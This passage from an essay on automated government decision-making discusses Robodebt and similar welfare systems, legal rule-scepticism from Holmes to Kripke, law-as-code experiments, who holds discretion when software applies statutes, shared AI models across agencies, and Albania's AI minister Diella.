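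A list of scandals therefore cannot show whether software breaks the law more often than officials do. Automation also carries a risk that scattered human error does not, because a single misreading of the law can affect everybody. The two totals are equal only because the example gives designers and officials the same chance of error. The designers' chance ought to be lower, because a government can have its best lawyers check one program before launch but cannot have them check every clerk. Australia's government lawyers did check the plan for Robodebt, and correctly warned that it might be unlawful.

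The record may also make machines look better than they are. Journalists and courts learn only of errors that somebody noticed, and a small uniform error, like that of the $194 machine, may escape everyone. Few audits have directly compared software with the officials it replaced. In one of them, the second MiDAS review, the software did worse than the officials.

### Who has to prove what

The worst systems also changed who had to prove the facts. Before Robodebt, an official who suspected an overpayment had to gather evidence of one. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to start the process, and if the claimant could not explain it, the debt stood. MiDAS treated a missing answer as grounds for a finding of fraud, and HMRC stopped payments to parents who had not yet shown that they were still in the country.

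Agencies sometimes have good reason to question a citizen, since she usually knows more about her own work than they do. A tax authority that could never infer anything from silence would also collect very little from people who ignore its letters. But an unanswered letter may have gone to an old address. Inferring guilt from silence is reasonable only if the agency knows that she received the question, could obtain the documents it asked for, and had no better explanation for not replying. Robodebt's pilots had shown that most people did not respond, so the department was relying on very weak evidence.

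Automation makes this shift tempting because it reduces the work of asking for the agency, but not the work of answering for the citizen. Suppose a department sends 20,000 letters a week at $1 each, and each recipient needs five hours to reply, including calls to two former employers. The department spends $20,000 a week and the public spends 100,000 hours. When officials had to spend hours on each file, they had a reason to concentrate on the strongest cases.

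### Finding and undoing a uniform error

Defenders of automation reply that an error everyone shares is easier to find and undo than thousands of different ones. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes part of this argument in *AI and Public Law* (2025). He says that automated systems can be built to leave a good audit trail, which lets reviewers see how officials used their power in each case. But he also thinks it naive to assume that automation will necessarily bring government closer to the ideal.

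Britain's state pension shows how badly manual administration can go wrong. In 2021 the National Audit Office reported that the pensions department had underpaid an estimated 134,000 people, most of them women, by about £1 billion in total. Some errors dated from 1985. The rules were complicated, and officials had to apply many of them by hand using old computer systems. The mistakes varied from file to file, so the department had to assign hundreds of staff to search for them, and some pensioners had died before anyone reached their files.

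By comparison, once Australia's government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts calculated that way and refund 381,000 people. The Ombudsman could say that exactly 964 people had lost payments under the outdated compliance rule. The defenders are right about calculating and returning money.

Their argument about finding errors is weaker. Agency staff are best placed to see that the same error affects every case, and they may not want to see it. Each Robodebt victim received one letter about one debt. When people complained or sued, the department could recalculate their debts without changing the method, as it did with Amato's. Something similar happened at Britain's state-owned Post Office, where faulty accounting software called Horizon made branches appear to be short of money. Ng reports that 736 branch managers were wrongfully prosecuted between 2000 and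 2014. Many said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having problems.

Repayment also comes too late to undo some of the damage. A refund does not reverse a bankruptcy, and the Australian settlement limits compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness to A$50,000. Agencies can also handle the later stages of repair badly. The Ombudsman's second report on the compliance system, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies had treated people whose payments they had unlawfully cancelled. The Ombudsman found their approach neither fair nor reasonable, according to *Vague and incoherent*, a summary of the report by the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group. The Robodebt claimants who asked for individual assessments should have their money by the end of July 2028, nearly twelve years after the scheme's full launch.

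## Are legal rules definite enough for a machine to follow?

Calling Robodebt's demands errors assumes that the statute had a definite meaning and that the software departed from it. Rule-sceptics doubt that legal rules have such meanings, or that the meanings make much difference to what officials do. Their doubts are a problem for both sides of the argument about machine government, because if no statute settles any case, a machine can't apply the law faithfully and its critics can't accuse it of misapplying the law.

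### Do rules cause decisions?

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, advised law students in *The Path of the Law* (1897) to look at law from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him. Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *Speed Limit, 85 MPH ... or 90... Maybe 95 ... Going Once, Twice* (2012), a post on a teaching blog, gives the example of a 25 mph zone where the police leave drivers alone until they reach 30. A follower of Holmes might argue that the limit there is really 30.

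Defining law as a prediction of what courts will decide works badly for automated government. A good lawyer could have predicted that the Federal Court would reject Robodebt's averaging. But if software also decided the appeals, the prediction would be about the software, and whatever it produced would be the law, so the system could never act unlawfully. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge deciding a case asks what the rule requires rather than predicting her own decision, and she may later conclude that she got it wrong. A programmer coding a statute also has to ask what the rule requires, and may also get it wrong.

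Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges usually start from a conclusion that feels right and then look for rules to support it. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment behaved as he would have expected. The defendant's character affected their votes, but none of them mentioned it.

If Frank was right about judges, that is a reason to prefer machines. In a coded-rule system the written instruction does cause the result, so raising the earnings threshold from $300 to $400 changes the payments. Language models are harder to assess, because the reasons they write may not reflect what produced the answer. But an agency can test whether a rule affects a model's answer by changing the rule and running the case again.

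Frank later attributed legal uncertainty more to facts than to rules. In *Courts on Trial* (1949) he argued that trials would be unpredictable even if every rule were clear, because somebody has to decide which witnesses to believe. Software also depends on getting the facts right. Robodebt did its arithmetic correctly but often applied it to false information.

### Contrary results from the same materials

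Other sceptics argue that a judge who sincerely tried to follow the legal materials would find support in them for either side. In a 1950 article, Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, listed 28 canons of statutory interpretation and paired each with one that pointed the other way. For example, courts must give effect to plain words, but not if the literal reading would lead to absurd results. If the claimant has a lodger three nights a week, the agency's lawyer can rely on the plain words "lives alone". Her own lawyer can reply that the extra money is for people with nobody to share the bills, and that withdrawing it because of a lodger who pays almost nothing would be absurd.

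Critical legal studies, a left-wing movement in American law schools in the 1970s and 1980s, extended the argument from canons to principles. Its members, including Duncan Kennedy and Roberto Unger, argued that whole fields of law contain opposing principles and that choosing between them is a political act. Two respectable contract decisions, which first-year law students still read together, fit their argument. In 1933 a federal appeals court ruled for a linoleum supplier that had mistakenly quoted too low a price and withdrawn it after a builder relied on it in his own bid. The builder had not yet accepted the offer, and an offer binds nobody until someone accepts it. In 1958 the California Supreme Court held a paving firm to a similar mistaken bid because the builder had reasonably relied on it.

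John Hasnas, a libertarian legal scholar, reached much the same view of legal materials from the opposite end of the political spectrum. *The Myth of the Rule of Law* (Hasnas, 1995) opens with a quiz on the First Amendment, under which "Congress shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech. Hasnas asks whether Congress may forbid citizens to reveal military secrets to the enemy in wartime, and whether the president may ban public criticism of his administration by executive order. Most people answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The literal wording suggests the opposite answers, because the first ban would be a law made by Congress and the president is not Congress. Hasnas argues that more careful drafting cannot fix this, because there is no such thing as "uninterpretable language". He thinks the law looks stable mainly because judges come from similar backgrounds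 and share assumptions.

A machine given the materials from the two building cases would still return an answer, and might return the same one a thousand times. If these sceptics are right, that consistency would come from the program, the prompt or the training, and would be no evidence that the law required the answer.

But the sceptics took most of their examples from appeals and constitutional disputes. People rarely pay for an appeal when the answer is obvious, so doubtful cases are far more common in published decisions than in everyday administration. Nobody goes to court over whether a woman of 40 has reached a pension age of 67. Most of the decisions that governments want to automate are more like the pension example than the linoleum example.

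### Vehicles in the park

Hart accepted part of the sceptics' case. In a 1958 article he gave the now familiar example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone cannot settle whether it covers roller skates, a toy car or a bicycle. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases, which he later called open texture. In the penumbra an official has to choose, and should do so with the rule's aims in mind. Hart thought many rule-sceptics were disappointed absolutists, who had found that rules leave some cases open and concluded that rules settle nothing.

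This view suits a cautious programme of automation, in which software decides the core cases and a person decides the doubtful ones. The programme depends on a person or a machine recognising which cases are doubtful.

Fuller replied in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review* that a rule's purpose matters even in its core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a policeman finds a passenger with a ticket who has fallen asleep upright while waiting for a delayed train. Nearby, a man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger has broken the rule as worded, but Fuller expected readers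 to think that it was aimed at the other man. On his account, a case feels easy when every plausible purpose of the rule leads to the same answer.

Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious or agreed purpose can give its words a different meaning from their usual one. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defended the usual meaning in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). He argued that the truck is a vehicle, and that a system that lets it in has decided to override what the rule means, which may or may not be wise.

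A sensor coded to detect sleep would fine the passenger. A language model given the facts and the rule might well let him off, so it can answer Fuller's objection as coded rules cannot. But his examples are persuasive because nearly everyone would guess the same purpose. If half the city wanted the station rule to keep benches free for passengers and the other half wanted it to keep homeless people out of sight, a model that decided by purpose would have to choose between those purposes.

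### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Speed limits should belong to the core if any rules do. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and gave the data, with the limits along the route, to 52 programmers. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

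The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and they had two weeks to write their programs. The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent, which could mean tolerating small infractions. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports that a typical driver would have received more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars.

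The spread is easy to reproduce. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second in a 55 mph zone, and a driver goes 57 mph for a minute, 55 for ten seconds, and then 63 for two minutes.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 180 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 2 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 10 mph over | 0 |

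All four programs apply the same limit and identify the same times when the driver was above it, but they differ in what they count as one offence. The legislature never needed to define this because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. Automation can create doubt about a rule that was clear enough for people. The car also unexpectedly went over the limit on hilly roads, even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

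Some of the variation came from the instructions, since a program that enforces the intent of the law should differ from one that enforces the letter, so the experiment does not show 52 different readings of one rule. Shay and colleagues blamed much of the variation on assumptions by programmers with no legal training, and thought that a proper specification and rigorous testing could reduce it. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other said she would if she could build in an exemption for herself.

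Legal training does not reliably prevent errors or disagreement when people turn law into code. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that gives legal advice. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a study in which legally trained people coded Australia's Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms.

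Checking finished code is also hard. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language made for statutes, describes a test in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and were then shown code with a planted bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven found the bug. The language's designers considered this very encouraging, since the lawyers were new to the language and the code covered unfamiliar American tax law. The result would be less encouraging for a government that relied on such a check.

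Not all of these studies support scepticism. Escher and colleagues could call the bankruptcy tools wrong only because the statute was definite enough, at least in places, to rule out their answers. The speed-limit programs show a gap in a rule, while the bankruptcy tools mostly show mistakes about what a rule says. A legislature or agency can fill a gap by choosing any sensible answer, but it can't make a mistaken reading correct by declaring it official unless it has the power to change the law.

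### Plus and quus

A more radical doubt applies even to arithmetic. The American philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as an argument that had struck him in reading Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

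*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. This is absurd, but it is hard to say which fact about her makes it false. Every sum she has done fits both addition and quus. She might say that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps, combining them and counting the result. The sceptic will ask how she knows that by "count" she did not mean something that also changes at 57. Each rule for interpreting the first rule raises the same question. She is disposed to answer 125, but that does not help either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry the one is adding badly, not correctly following some other rule.

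Kripke argued that she cannot settle what she means by "plus" by building a calculator or writing a program and declaring that she means whatever it computes. A program written on paper consists of symbols, and the sceptic can ask what they mean. A physical machine will wear out after a finite number of sums, so it never gives an answer for most pairs of numbers. It can also print a wrong result when wires melt or gears slip. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which results are malfunctions, because to call a result wrong, someone must already know what the machine was supposed to compute.

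Cases like quus also occur in public administration. In the early 1990s Mary Bandar, who was 104, received an invitation to join a kindergarten because a computer in Minnesota stored only the last two digits of her birth year. The program's method agreed with the rule on school age for most people but not for her. The computer worked properly and followed its instructions exactly. People knew it was a mistake because they knew what the rule was for and how everyone applied it.

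That is also the main reply to Kripke's sceptic. Wittgenstein wrote that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it in what they do. Children learn to add by practising with people who correct them, and almost everyone who learns gives the same answers. Kripke's own solution was that talk of following a rule makes sense within a community that agrees in its responses and corrects those who deviate. Other philosophers reject his reading of Wittgenstein but agree that shared practice is enough. If the sceptic's argument defeated legal rules, it would defeat addition too, so it gives no special reason to distrust statutes.

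In Italy's electoral law, practice settles a question that the text leaves open. After a general election, officials distribute each party's seats among 27 constituencies, and must skip any party that has already reached its national total. The text does not specify the order of the steps across constituencies. This matters if, for example, a party is owed one more seat and has a claim to it in both Turin and Naples. If officials finish one constituency before starting the next, the party wins the seat in whichever of the two they handle first.

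In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) ran three readings of this provision on the votes from 2022. Under the one-at-a-time reading, reversing the order of the constituencies replaced six deputies, and 1,000 random orders gave 560 different outcomes. The reading that officials actually use does not depend on the order. It is not the most obvious reading of the text, but a program based on it matched the official result in 389 of 391 seats. Coppola claims that a computer could run all three readings from the wording, not that a court would accept each of them. Writing the provision as code exposed a problem that a lawyer reading clause by clause might never notice, because no single sentence is obscure.

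If practice fixes what rules mean, a machine cannot settle their meaning alone. Its outputs are right or wrong depending on whether competent people would accept them, so someone has to keep checking. Coded rules also capture the practice only as it stood when a programmer wrote them. A language model is more likely to have absorbed the practice, because it has learned from an enormous record of people using words and correcting one another. Researchers can measure how well it has done so.

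### Rules written for AI models

AI companies govern their models partly through written rules in ordinary language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules a constitution, and during training a model judges which responses comply with them. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much models agree on what such rules require. They reworded 56 rules from the constitution as commands and asked five mid-sized models from Alibaba, Google and Meta whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied.

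For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of the two required that a response "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to interpret when the request is to fix a spreadsheet.

Because a single dissenter among the five models counts as disagreement, the panel would disagree about half the time if each model independently erred in 13% of cases. So for most of the 20 rules, the disagreement may be partly ordinary error by models that were not the strongest even in 2025. For the panel to disagree in 85% of cases, each model would have to depart from the common answer about a third of the time, which looks more like a defect in the rule. The rules are also far vaguer than a benefits statute, so we can infer little from the results about whether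 models would disagree over a pension age, but rather more about phrases such as "exceptional circumstances".

He and colleagues then tried two remedies that lawyers would recognise. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly by the text or broadly by the purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, though not every instruction worked for every rule. Without such instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly, but more so for some rules than for others. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI that follows law, lists the method of interpretation, which an instruction to "follow the law" leaves open, among the decisions that designers must make.

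The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. The researchers had one model judge each case under twelve interpretive strategies and scored the disagreement from 0, when all twelve matched, to 1, when they split evenly. Another model then reworded the rule until the score fell. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required them not to "promote or condone" such things, and the average score fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

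Under the first version, an interpreter has to decide whether a response that doesn't mention torture, such as a recipe for soup, breaks the rule, whereas under the second it plainly doesn't. But the revision also turned a duty to speak up against torture into a duty not to encourage it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, and the new rule is probably more sensible for a chatbot. In a statute, however, the difference between a duty to oppose cruelty and a duty not to condone it could decide whether a care home's manager was liable for saying nothing. He and his colleagues accept that interpreting a rule more consistently does not guarantee interpreting it as the rulemaker intended.

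### The official story

Posner's "paradox of the official story" applies Frank's doubt about judges to language models. If Frank was right, a model trained on published opinions learns how judges justify their decisions, which may not be how they reach them. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture, the model has no direct access to the motives and institutional pressures behind those decisions.

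Judges write their opinions as if rules decided the cases. An AI that has learned only from those opinions might actually decide cases by the rules, which could appeal to anyone who wants officials to follow the declared rules. GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal are consistent with this possibility, since they favoured precedent over sympathy.

The published rules may have developed on the assumption that judges would quietly soften them. Suppose a country's courts have held for fifty years that a tenant who pays the rent a day late loses the lease, unless the landlord has waived the deadline. Judges who pity a tenant tend to find a waiver on very little evidence and describe that evidence in their opinions as ample. Landlords and their lawyers know from experience that a tenant will not be evicted for paying a day late. A model that learned the rule from the opinions, then looked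 for real evidence of a waiver in the case files, would evict tenants whom judges would have let stay. Its decisions would follow the published law but upset the expectations of everyone who had learned the law by watching the courts.

It is unclear how far real models have this problem. They learn from the outcomes of cases as well as the reasons given, so a model could learn that pitiable tenants nearly always win. The training data probably also includes the realists' own books and articles. Where an agency mostly applies clear rules to agreed facts, the official account of how cases are decided may be close to the truth, because a judge's sympathy has little room to affect the result.

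### Making one reading final

Hart compared courts to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the players also know the scoring rule and can tell when he has applied it wrongly. In a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer announces. A computer program that decides benefits claims could be like the scorer in either game, whatever its code. It is like the first scorer as long as people compare its decisions with the statute and correct the wrong ones. If they stop, claimants are entitled to whatever the program decides.

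When the legal materials support more than one result, people gain certainty if a program settles on one of them. The woman with the part-time lodger can find out before she applies whether she "lives alone", and so can everyone else in her position. A critical legal scholar could welcome this and still insist that somebody had made a political choice. The certainty does not show that the chosen reading was already the law. A program can make a wrong reading of a clear statute just as certain, as Robodebt did for four years.

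A legislature could remove the gap between the code and the law by enacting the code. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers this and finds it drastic. Anyone who objected to a result would have to object to the law itself, since there would be no separate text to check the program against, and only people who can read code could look up the law. For a provision like Italy's seat allocation, which is entirely arithmetic, enacting the code might be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. The legislature would have to choose how the steps fit together before anyone knew which candidates stood to gain.

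Even then, people would need to know what the code was meant to compute before they could say a computer had run it wrongly. Enacting a harsh rule can also make it lawful, but not less harsh. If Australia's parliament had put the averaging formula into the statute, Tess would have owed the $4,550. But the government would have had to propose the formula openly and win a vote on it.

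## Who holds discretion once officials no longer decide cases?

Before a program can apply a statute, somebody has to decide how to read it. When clerks handled claims, they made that choice one case at a time. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines who made it after two Dutch agencies replaced their clerks with computers.

### From the counter to the server room

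The public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis borrowed the term "street-level bureaucrat" from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. It means an official who deals with people directly and has real freedom in how to treat them. Lipsky argued in 1980 that these officials' habits and shortcuts in effect become the government's policy.

The officials who awarded Dutch student grants fitted this description well. They had to judge whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They often knew the students and phoned to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

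Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in great detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency linked its system to the tax authority's income records. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, whose employees build software, manage the process or answer questions from the public, but do not decide individual grants.

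Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. A new law then moved these offences out of criminal law, and now a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law did not allow the prosecutor to reduce it. At first the agency left its telephone number off the letters, as Australia's welfare department later did with Robodebt.

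Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to agencies that process huge numbers of cases under a legal framework, and they saw much to like in the change. One advantage is that a computer, unlike an official, does not look out of the window to see whether the applicant came by car. They cite Dutch research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when software supported only part of the decision, because officials then relied on it too heavily, so the half-automated stage may be the worst of the three. In Michigan, however, fraud findings were less often wrong when staff had some part in them.

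The designers of the student grants system had to interpret a rule on travel expenses to turn it into code, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. Hobbes's objection now applied to the designers, and few students would have known who they were.

### Who decides what "lives alone" means

Take again the statute that gives extra help to anyone who "lives alone", and the claimant whose lodger stays three nights a week. Before automation, a caseworker would have decided the claim, perhaps after visiting and asking who paid the bills. She would have signed the letter, her supervisor could have overruled her, and a tribunal could have asked for her reasons. Another caseworker might have decided the opposite, and probably no one would have noticed.

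In an automated agency, the decision starts with the legislators, whom voters can remove. They chose the law's wording and perhaps never thought about lodgers. An analyst in the ministry then writes a specification for the software. If she decides that anyone who sleeps at the address at least four nights a week belongs to the household, she settles the lodger's case and thousands of others. The minister answers to parliament for her decision, but that means little if the specification is an internal document that no member of parliament has seen.

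The programmer then finds that the agency has no data on where people sleep. It has the population register, and the lodger is registered at the claimant's address because his bank required an address. The programmer therefore tests whether only one adult is registered there, and treats a missing record as a shared household. Programmers fill such gaps in very different ways, as the speed-limit experiment showed. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". The programmer here answers only to a manager, who may not realise there was a choice to make. If an AI agent wrote the code, the programmer may not realise it either.

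The programmer often works for an outside company. That company might sell the same product to five agencies, use one definition of a household for all of them, and charge for any change. It answers to its owners and, to the extent the contract requires, to the agency. Smuha points out that agencies outsource this work because they lack technical expertise, which also makes it hard for them to check what they have bought.

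Finally, the agency may pass unusual cases to a language model. The developer's training choices then affect whether three nights a week counts as living together. The developer's engineers have probably never heard of this benefit, and may work in a country whose voters do not pay for it. When the claimant phones to complain, the help desk staff cannot change the analyst's specification, the code or the model.

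A statistical system may apply a rule that nobody chose. Idaho used one to set care budgets for disabled adults. Smuha reports that the formula cut a person's budget by $8,095 for having an additional neurological impairment and by $5,715 for needing help with eating. This was probably because some inputs nearly always occurred together. When that happens, the statistical method cannot separate their effects on costs, and may give one input too large a positive weight and another a negative weight to compensate. The state's officials were answerable for using the formula, but none could give a reason for those cuts, because none had intended them.

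### Algorithmic rule by law

Smuha, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, has the fullest theory of what can go wrong. Under "algorithmic rule by law", a government applies the law through centralised software that a few people can shape and change out of sight, and the law stops protecting people from those in power. She summarises the theory in a post for a book symposium, Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, which names five "pathologies":

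| Pathology | What happens |
|---|---|
| Primacy of techno-rationality | Officials put efficiency above rights and fairness |
| Supremacy of coders | The people who design the software gain power that trained civil servants used to hold |
| Automation of legalism | The code fixes one narrow reading, and nobody can soften it in a hard case |
| Deficit of accountability | Secrecy makes it difficult for parliaments, courts and the public to check what the government does |
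| Systemic vulnerability | The legal system depends on infrastructure that someone can alter almost instantly |

A government can end up there through negligence, which is how Smuha sees the Dutch childcare scandal, or on purpose. Her examples of deliberate use include DOGE's termination of grants and Hungary's plan to use facial recognition to monitor Pride gatherings. She chose to study harmful cases and says that automation need not end this way. Her theory is therefore a list of risks, some more closely tied to automation than others.

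The preference for efficiency comes mostly from the people in charge. When Indiana invited bids to automate its welfare system, its stated aims included moving people "off the welfare rolls". A state could have bought much the same technology to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never claimed them.

Some power for designers is unavoidable, since somebody must decide in advance how to read the law. But "supremacy of coders" is a misleading name for it. Robodebt's unlawful instruction came from senior officials, not programmers. Smuha partly concedes this when she adds that the choices may really belong to whoever pays the coders' salaries.

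Legalism is a weakness of coded rules. Smuha rightly argues that programmers cannot fully fix it by adding exceptions, because nobody can foresee every situation. But an agency can send unforeseen situations to a person, and a language model can at least take account of a fact that no programmer planned for. Human officials can also be extremely legalistic, as Dutch tax officials were for years in their own reading of the childcare statute.

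Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between the staff and the software. They argue that this results from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, and that AI is not to blame. An agency can require a system that keeps full records, and name a person who answers for what the system does. Schmitz and Bryson also warn that the belief that AI must be opaque can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that expects no explanations may buy a system that cannot give any.

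The vulnerability of centralised software is harder to blame on bad deployment, because the central control that lets a government fix an error for everyone also lets it impose one. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release immigrants. After President Trump ordered more detention in his first term, Smuha reports, the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. Officers were already bound by the order, but now none of them could get different advice from the system. Governments can also use existing infrastructure for new purposes. Belgium installed number-plate cameras after the 2016 terrorist attacks to catch terrorists and other criminals, and later used them to find drivers who were behind on fines, taxes or alimony. In the extreme case, whoever controls such systems might use them to seize power.

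Schmitz and Bryson favour AI in government but accept that it threatens the variety of moral outlooks among civil servants. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that this variety helps civil servants correct one another and makes it possible for some to question an instruction or blow the whistle. Good records cannot replace these checks. The same variety also makes decisions less consistent. An asylum office full of independent-minded judges is harder to turn to a bad purpose, but an applicant's chances are also likely to depend on which judge hears the case, as they did in Miami. An agency that automates its routine cases can keep enough experienced staff to preserve some dissent, though it will save less money.

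### The same model in every office

When each agency writes its own code, a mistake in one system normally stays there. But only a few companies make the best language models, so the same model might help to draft a regulation, decide claims under it, and review the appeals. Kolt expects that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on such roles.

The danger is greatest when a model reviews its own work. Suppose an agency uses a model to decide a million claims a year, and it gets 5% of them, or 50,000, wrong. A second system then reviews every decision. If the reviewer makes its mistakes independently and misses one error in ten, 5,000 wrong decisions remain. But if the reviewer is the same model, it may misread the rule in the same way. If it repeats 80% of the errors and catches nine in ten of the rest, 41,000 wrong decisions remain, although every claimant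 has formally had a review. An agency could reduce this problem by using another company's model for appeals, but the two might have learned the same mistakes from similar texts. A human reviewer would probably make different mistakes.

Governments may also become more dependent on their suppliers than the suppliers are on them. Schmitz and Bryson note that a provider could neglect support or security, go bankrupt, or lose interest in a product, and that an AI system a government cannot do without could be used to blackmail it. Even an agency that runs its own copy of a model did not choose how the company trained it.

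That training includes values. Anthropic sets out Claude's values in a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. No legislature approved either. Suppose a developer teaches its model to give people the benefit of the doubt, and a benefits office asks the model about 50,000 claimants who may or may not live alone. If the model's leaning changes one answer in ten in the claimant's favour, and living alone entitles a claimant to an extra $1,000 a year, the developer has in effect added $5 million a year to the benefits budget. A developer that taught its model to be suspicious could cut the budget by as much.

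Officials also bring values to work that no legislature approved, learned from their families, religions and universities. Nobody publishes those values, whereas anyone can read a developer's constitution and object to it. But officials' values differ and partly cancel out, while a model's leaning is the same in every office that uses it. The developer can also revise the constitution without asking the governments that use its models. And the constitution states the values the developer wants the model to have, which may differ somewhat from those it learned.

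### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put a virtual minister, an AI system called Diella, in charge of cleaning up public tenders. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and launched it as a chatbot that January. So the prime minister gives Diella its role, a state agency runs it, and it depends on foreign companies.

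More than a year later, there was still no public record of Diella deciding a tender. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. According to a government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. In the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*, Rama promises that everything will go through Diella. According to the government's own, more modest summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage, but people will make the decisions.

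Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. In December 2025, its director general and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. The alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged both officials but indicted neither. In late September, *Nga tenderët e AKSHI-t te komunikimet me SHISH-in* (2026), a report by the news site Albeu, described the former director as still under investigation, with her house arrest reduced to a duty to report to the authorities. Police had arrested the two alleged ringleaders over the summer, one in France and one in Albania.

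Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and the allegations do not show that the software did anything wrong. But they illustrate how much of a corrupt tender can happen outside the software's control. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and received death threats meant to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Even a system that scored every bid perfectly could score only the bids that companies dared to submit, using criteria that somebody else had written. It would still remove one opportunity for bribery, since nobody could pay an evaluator to prefer a worse bid. That would be worth having in a country with Albania's problems, if someone independent of AKSHI could check the scoring.

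### Choices made in writing

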